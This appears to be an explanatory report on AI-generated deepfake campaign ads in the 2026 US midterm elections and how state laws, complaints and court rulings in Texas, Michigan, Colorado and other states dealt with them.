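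Texas's deepfake ban is vulnerable because, as the free-speech group FIRE points out, a Texas appeals court had already found a similar law unconstitutional. That law, known as the "True Source" law, made it a crime to pretend that a campaign message came from someone else, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result, and the deepfake ban requires the same intent. A Texas prosecutor could argue that a fake video deceives people more seriously than a message with a false source, but would expect the defence to cite the True Source case early.

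### How common the ads were

The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted 220 AI-generated political ads up to 11 October 2026, backed by $137 million, according to Raw Story's *‘Want some crack?’* (2026). That averages about $620,000 an ad, so many were serious campaign productions rather than hobbyists' jokes. Raw Story described Republicans and their allies as flooding the midterms with AI attack ads. Dale Leal (2026) also reported more than 200 AI-generated ads in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* and noted that their effect on voters was still unknown.

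These totals are not counts of illegal ads, because an AI-made ad can be lawful if it carries a label, depicts nobody falsely, or concerns a race that the state's law does not cover.

### Texas

The best-known criminal complaint of the autumn came from Texas. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, a Republican, published AI-generated ads attacking his Democratic opponent, state representative Vikki Goodwin. One showed her at a football game in a shirt that read "taxes" instead of "Texas" (Walker, 2026, *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*). The San Antonio Current reported that the video portrayed her as a spoilsport at a University of Texas game and also imitated two other Democrats, James Talarico and Gina Hinojosa.

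Vikki Goodwin filed a police complaint against Texas Lt. Governor Dan Patrick over his ads, Leggio (2026) reported on 21 September in *Vikki Goodwin files police complaint on Dan Patrick ads*. The complaint covered two ads, according to Freemon and Dial (2026) in *Criminal complaint filed against Texas Lt. Governor Dan Patrick*. Patrick's campaign called them obvious parody.

Texas bans deepfakes within 30 days of an election. Counted back from election day, 3 November, that period started on 4 October, about two weeks after Goodwin complained. She argued that the count should run from the start of early voting on 19 October, which would mean the ban applied from 19 September. Her reading fits the law's purpose, since a fake released before early voting can mislead the people who vote then. But this is a criminal law, and courts usually resolve doubts about such laws in favour of the accused.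 If Patrick posted the ads before 19 September, a prosecutor would also have had to argue that leaving a video online counts as publishing it again.

The complaint also faced difficulty because the Texas law requires proof of intent to deceive, according to the Dallas Express. The pun on the shirt suggests that Patrick wanted viewers to laugh at Goodwin's tax record, not to believe that she owned the shirt. The complaint would have been much stronger if the fake had shown her promising to raise taxes.

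Patrick does not appear to have been charged over the ads. His campaign had taken them down by 2 October, when Walker's article appeared, two days before the ban clearly applied. The law or the bad publicity may have influenced that decision, but campaigns also routinely change their ads as an election approaches.

Texas also considered a labelling rule. Representative Dade Phelan's bill, HB 366, passed the state House, but the Senate, where Patrick presides, never assigned it to a committee, according to the Dallas Observer. The newspaper acknowledged that this might be a coincidence.

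Texas's other prominent AI ads concerned the US Senate race, in which Talarico, the Democratic candidate, faced Republican Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general. Paxton's campaign released an ad in which Talarico appeared to read invented Bible passages. Talarico's spokesman told the San Antonio Current that Paxton was using deepfakes to "literally put words in James' mouth". In an ad from the National Republican Senatorial Committee, an AI version of Talarico read out things the real Talarico had said. That ad carried a watermark disclosing the use of AI, and on X it also had a community note, proposed by an experimental AI contributor, labeling the video a deepfake.

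According to The Dallas Express, the Texas law covers only state-level races, so it applied to neither ad. Even if it had applied, the watermark would not have been a defence, because Texas does not exempt labelled fakes. The committee's ad is also harder to classify than Paxton's, because Talarico never gave the performance in the video, but a viewer who thought it was real would still get an accurate idea of some things he had said.

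### Michigan

Michigan allows deepfakes with a label, and at least one candidate for governor made the label part of his ad's script. In June 2026, Republican Aric Nesbitt published an ad in which he drove a tractor towards the Democratic governor, Gretchen Whitmer, who had fallen. At the end, an AI version of Dana Nessel, the Democratic attorney general, said that "Michigan law requires me to tell you" that the video was AI-generated. Hermani (2026) wrote in *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan's new deepfake law ready?* that the ad shocked some viewers. Nesbitt later left the race.

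Another Republican candidate, Perry Johnson, published an AI ad that showed him dodging punches from his rival John James. By mid-July, AI-generated ads in Michigan had led to only one campaign finance complaint.

Nesbitt's ad suggests that labels do not always ruin satire. He made the required words funny, but he could do so only because Michigan let a character speak them. This approach would not help a comedian who has to put text across the screen, or one whose joke depends on viewers believing it at first.

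The ad also shows the limits of labeling. It labeled the scene as fake, but few people could have thought that a candidate had really chased the governor with a tractor. Those who were shocked were presumably objecting to the violence. Jackson (2026), in *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it*, suggested that regulation in Michigan and other states may not change what people see.

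### Colorado

The fullest test of a deepfake law during the campaign took place in Colorado. In June 2026 the Independence Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a 45-second video against Proposition NN, a ballot measure to let the state keep more tax revenue and spend it on schools. In it, an AI version of Senator Cathy Kipp, a Democrat who had sponsored the measure, plays a shop cashier who refuses to give a customer his change because management has decided to keep it for education.

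Kipp, who was running for re-election, filed her complaint on 5 August, the day Colorado's labelling rule began to apply, 90 days before the vote. It was the first complaint filed within the law's time limits, according to Colorado Newsline's *Colorado Senator Cathy Kipp submits first complaint under state’s deepfake disclosure law*.

The video did show a notice for about three seconds, in small text that read "AI generated content because who gets a human cashier these days?" The law requires a set statement that the video "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful", in text about as large as the other text. The institute's notice was too small and used the wrong words.

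The secretary of state's office decided on 19 August to investigate. Its Elections Division then pursued the case, arguing that the institute had left out the clear disclaimer the law required. In October, CBS News reported in *Deepfake ad of Colorado state senator prompts first-of-its-kind court case* (2026) that the dispute could set a precedent.

*Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* (Focal News, 2026) reports that hearing officer Macon Cowles agreed that the notice was deficient but dismissed the complaint because the law excludes satire and parody. The statute defines neither word. The Elections Division had argued that the video was campaign advocacy rather than satire, and that it did not parody anything identifiable that Kipp had said or done. The institute's lawyer replied that no reasonable person would take the scene for a real event.

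Cowles seems to have been right. A political cartoon can be both satire and campaign advocacy, and the video mocked Kipp for a measure she had sponsored. Under the Division's definition, satirists could have exaggerated a politician's words but not invented a scene about the politician's policy.

This decision rested on the exemption in the statute and, like the Montana regulator's decision about Bartel's mailers, did not depend on the First Amendment. But in both states, the speaker was under investigation for months before the decision.

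Focal News reported the dismissal on 25 November, three weeks after voters had approved Proposition NN. Kipp therefore could not get the video labeled before the election, nor could the institute clear its name. Nobody can refile the complaint, but two other complaints under the same law were still awaiting review.

### Letters, and an investigation in Vermont

Some candidates sent legal threats about ads that no state deepfake law covered. In August, Congressman Derrick Van Orden, a Wisconsin Republican, posted an AI video in which his Democratic opponent, Rebecca Cooke, appeared to say she wanted to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible". Walker reported that Cooke's lawyers sent Van Orden a cease-and-desist letter on 30 September. Van Orden responded with an AI video of a duck yelling "cease and desist".

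Wisconsin requires labels on some AI-made campaign messages. The rule is part of the state's campaign finance law, which covers state and local candidates, so it probably did not apply to a congressman's post.

In North Carolina, Democrat Jessica Bichler sent a similar letter to her opponent, state senator Michael Lee, over his AI-generated ads. North Carolina has no law against using AI in campaign ads, so she would have needed another legal basis, such as defamation. A letter like this has no legal force of its own, but it can generate news coverage and may frighten a small campaign.

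A federal judge in Vermont stopped the state's attorney general from investigating a person who made a satirical AI video about a member of Congress, according to *Democrat AG Targeted a Content Creator for Bashing Leftist Candidate* (Charles, 2026), an article on the conservative site Townhall. It is unclear whether the investigation relied on an election deepfake law, so the ruling may not concern those laws. But it suggests that a court may step in before a speaker is fined or charged.

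### Gaps that the courts did not create

State deepfake laws would not have covered many of the year's prominent ads even if nobody had sued. The largest gap is federal elections. Louisiana's labelling rule, for example, does not cover federal candidates, so it did not apply to an ad in the state's Republican primary for the US Senate that depicted one candidate busing undocumented immigrants to polling places.

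Colorado Newsline reported that Colorado's law covers federal as well as state candidates. Minnesota's ban does too. The Federal Election Campaign Act may override these laws in federal races. It overrides state law "with respect to election to Federal office", and courts have usually read this to cover campaign finance and disclosure while leaving states free to punish things like voter fraud. A label on a congressional candidate's ad looks much like disclosure, but no court appears to have decided whether the Act overrides state deepfake laws.

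In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write rules for AI in campaign ads, saying that an existing ban on fraudulently posing as another candidate or party applied regardless of the technology used. That ban covers misrepresenting who is behind a message, so an ad that openly comes from Paxton's campaign and shows a fake Talarico probably does not violate it.

Broadcasters cannot do much about candidates' own ads either, because federal law forbids a station that sells airtime to a candidate from censoring the ad. In *Farmers Union v. WDAY* (1959), the Supreme Court held that stations are therefore immune from state defamation claims over what the candidate says. A state that punished stations for airing a candidate's deepfake would face the same objection, which helps explain why so many deepfake laws exempt stations. Stations may refuse ads from outside groups, so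 deepfakes from those groups are easier to keep off television than deepfakes from candidates.

Enforcement can also be slow. Colorado took almost four months to resolve a complaint about a video, even though the video carried its maker's logo. If an anonymous account had posted it, the state would probably have had to subpoena the platform to identify the owner, who might have lived abroad and ignored the case. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Deepfake Guidance Document* says candidates can also sue, but they would have the same trouble finding an anonymous defendant.

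### The Justice Department's task force

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state laws that the administration considers "onerous" to AI development, and directed agencies to withhold funding from states that regulate AI. According to Alston & Bird's *State of the (Artificial) Union* (2026), the order made exceptions for state laws on children's safety, data centre construction and government purchases of AI. Election deepfake laws are not among the exceptions, so the task force could in principle join the challenges to them.

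It does not appear to have done so by early December 2026. Private challengers brought the cases that have produced rulings, and AI Challenge Watch classifies the Montana suit as a private challenge.

The order's aim may be one reason. Most election deepfake laws regulate people who publish campaign messages and put no duty on AI developers. It would be hard to argue that Montana's label requirement slows the development of new models. Challengers were also winning many of these cases without federal help. The threat to funding could still discourage a legislature from passing a new law, though states have kept passing them.

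### What the rulings changed

The rulings allowed Bartel to send unlabelled mailers in Montana's legislative races and Dawn O'Brien to post her altered pictures of Hawaii's governor while he ran for re-election. They also allowed Kohls and The Babylon Bee to mock California's candidates without the state's label.

The wider use of AI ads is much harder to attribute to the courts. The ads that drew national attention came from Texas, Wisconsin, Louisiana, North Carolina, Michigan and Colorado, and no court had blocked an election deepfake law in any of those states. The Texas Senate ads were legal because of the scope of the state's law, Lee's because North Carolina had no law, and the cashier video because Colorado exempts satire. All of these ads could still have run even if California, Hawaii and Montana had won every case.

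That comparison is biased, though, because reporters tend to hear about an ad when its target files a complaint. Candidates in California and Hawaii had less reason to file one under laws that officials could not enforce, so some deceptive ads there may have attracted little notice.

The rulings could also have made officials elsewhere reluctant to enforce similar laws and campaigns less inclined to obey them. Two examples are evidence against these effects. Colorado's Elections Division pursued the Independence Institute months after federal judges had ruled against California and Hawaii, and Nesbitt labelled his ad in June 2026, when both rulings were already public. These examples cannot rule out caution in other states, where officials seldom have to explain why they didn't pursue a complaint.
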